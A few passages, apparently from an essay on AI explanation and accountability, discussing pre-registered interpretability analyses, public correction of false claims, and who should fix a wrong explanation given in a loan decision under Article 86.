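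Pre-registration makes it harder for researchers to change the question after seeing the answer. Mahale registered the analysis plan in advance and recorded every later deviation from it. One registered test asked whether the filed statements differed more than the behaviour of the circuits behind them. They did, by 33 percentage points, and the required difference was 10. But when Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the difference missed the threshold at six of the ten sizes and was reversed at five. Mahale reported both results because the registered one alone would have misled readers. Registration preserved the original question but did not ensure that it was a good one. It also suits exploratory work poorly, since researchers looking for unknown mechanisms cannot say in advance what they will find.

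None of these measures helps people who relied on a mistake unless someone tells them about it. Andreessen Horowitz's claim about the black box stayed on Parliament's website after its backers had conceded that it was false. A correction should appear wherever the original did. Companies have a reason to avoid public corrections, which draw attention to errors that might otherwise go unnoticed. Critics and regulators could weaken that incentive by treating failure to correct a known error as worse than the original mistake.

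In the loan case, the vendor would have to tell its client banks that it had misidentified the component. Each bank would then have to find the applicants who had received the false reason, rerun their files and reopen any decision that rested on a faulty record. Article 86 does not mention correcting an explanation that turns out to be false, and BEUC's recommendations do not include a duty to do so. A rule would have to place that duty on the bank, because the vendor may not know who the applicants are.
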